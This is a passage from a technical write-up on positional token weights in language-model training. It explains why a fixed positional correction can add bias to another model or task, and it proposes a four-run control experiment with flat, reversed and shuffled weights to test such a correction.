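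Researchers usually can't move a token within a response without changing its meaning, so they can't easily isolate the effect of its position. Suppose the observed training signal at position $t$ is the product of the position's real importance $m(t)$ and the architecture's distortion $b(t)$. Doubling $m$ and halving $b$ for late tokens leaves the product unchanged but quadruples their corrective weight $m(t)/b(t)$. A designer who has only the observed signal must therefore assume either $m$ or $b$ to set the weight.

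Extra measurements, such as success rates from resampled continuations, can separate the two curves, but the extra compute they require removes the main practical advantage of a fixed weight.

### A correction borrowed from another model

A fixed weight also has to suit every model that uses it. Overall, DeBERTa favored the last option and AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the first. Their gaps on GSM8K in running text were 37.2 and 18.2 points, respectively. If these directions also hold on GSM8K, and a correction shifts every model by the same number of points, then removing DeBERTa's gap would widen AllenAI-Llama-8B's to 55.4 points.

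Counting a preference for the last option as positive, a correction fitted to DeBERTa subtracts 37.2. DeBERTa ends at zero, but AllenAI-Llama-8B goes from −18.2 to

$$-18.2 - 37.2 = -55.4.$$

The model's preference for the first option has tripled. Real effects wouldn't add this neatly, since accuracy must stay between 0 and 100% and a correction that removes a direction from one model's representation can't be copied directly into another. But any fixed adjustment has the wrong sign for a model with the opposite bias.

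A correction that removes bias on one task can introduce it on another, even when the model stays the same. Under the same assumption, a correction that removed Skywork-Llama-8B's 24.3-point gap on GSM8K would create an equally large gap in the opposite direction on BigBench, where the model had none.

### A test for a positional prior

To test whether a positional prior corrects a bias, researchers should train the same model four times on the same prompts, changing only the weights:

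- The designed weights, scaled to average 1 over each response.
- Flat weights of 1.
- Reversed weights, which emphasize the positions that the design neglects.
- The designed weights in random order, shuffled anew for each response.

How to reverse a curve depends on its shape. Decaying weights can be applied in reverse order, but a symmetrical U is the same in both directions, so it has to be inverted by replacing $w$ with $2-w$. A U with weights of 1.5 at the ends and 0.75 in the middle then becomes a hump with 0.5 at the ends and 1.25 in the middle. Inversion doesn't suit steep decay because it can make weights negative. With $\gamma = 0.98$ over 200 tokens and weights scaled to average 1, the first token has a weight of about 4.1. Inversion would change that to −2.1, which would train the model against its good openings.

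Repeatedly shuffling the weights across positions keeps the same set of weights but gives every position an average weight of 1. If the shuffled weights do as well as the designed ones, the benefit comes from having uneven weights, not from where they fall. A single shuffle used throughout training would be a poor control because it would still be a positional prior, though a jagged one.

Researchers have already used similar controls for measured weights. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of a rejected response its own weight. Giving every such token the average weight, 0.489, recovered much of the method's stability, so a good part of the benefit came from scale. The designed weights still beat these uniform weights by 2.1 points and random weights by 3.4. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), replacing $w$ with $2-w$ reduced accuracy on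 logic puzzles to about the level of plain GRPO, which suggests that the original weights emphasized the right tokens. For positional weights, beating the baseline may not show that the weights emphasize the right positions, since all four GRPO-λ variants beat GRPO despite emphasizing different ones.

The four runs also have to match in response length. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) included a version of DPO that reduces the weight of every token in the longer response of each pair by the same factor. The trained model wrote much shorter responses. Its win rate fell by 10%, but its length-controlled win rate rose by 9.3%, so whether it improved depends on the measure. A length penalty would be a bad way to match the runs, because it could itself change confidence and accuracy. Comparing checkpoints that write equally long responses,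 or responses within the same range of lengths, avoids adding another correction.

The researchers should then measure each kind of bias that the prior is meant to correct. To test reading, they can place the same fact at five or more points in a document. To test a judge, they can swap the order of the responses. To test the training signal, they can measure gradients at each response position, preferably on lists of independent items that make sense in any order. None of the tasks, and only some of the models, should have been used to choose the weights. Each result should include accuracy at every position, along with length and stated confidence.

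The flat run also shows how much ordinary training changes the bias. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, the middle of the influence curve deepened relative to the end over the first 100 steps of pretraining, without positional weights.

| If the designed weights work by | Accuracy | Gap between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a distortion | Higher than in the other three runs | Smaller than with flat weights; reversed weights widen it |
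| Emphasizing the tokens that matter | Higher than in the other three runs | About the same as with flat weights |
| Making the weights uneven | Higher than flat, but no better than shuffled | No consistent pattern |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the first two rows.

The test needs many questions because it compares one gap with another. If accuracy is around 70% and answers are independent, 500 questions per position give a margin of error of about 8 points on the change in a gap between two positions. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 8,000 questions per position. Using the same questions at every position and in every run lowers that number. However, the gains of one or two points typical of the training experiments with fixed weights would still be hard to attribute to a change in bias. Repeated training runs are also necessary, since more questions don't reduce the variation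 between random seeds.
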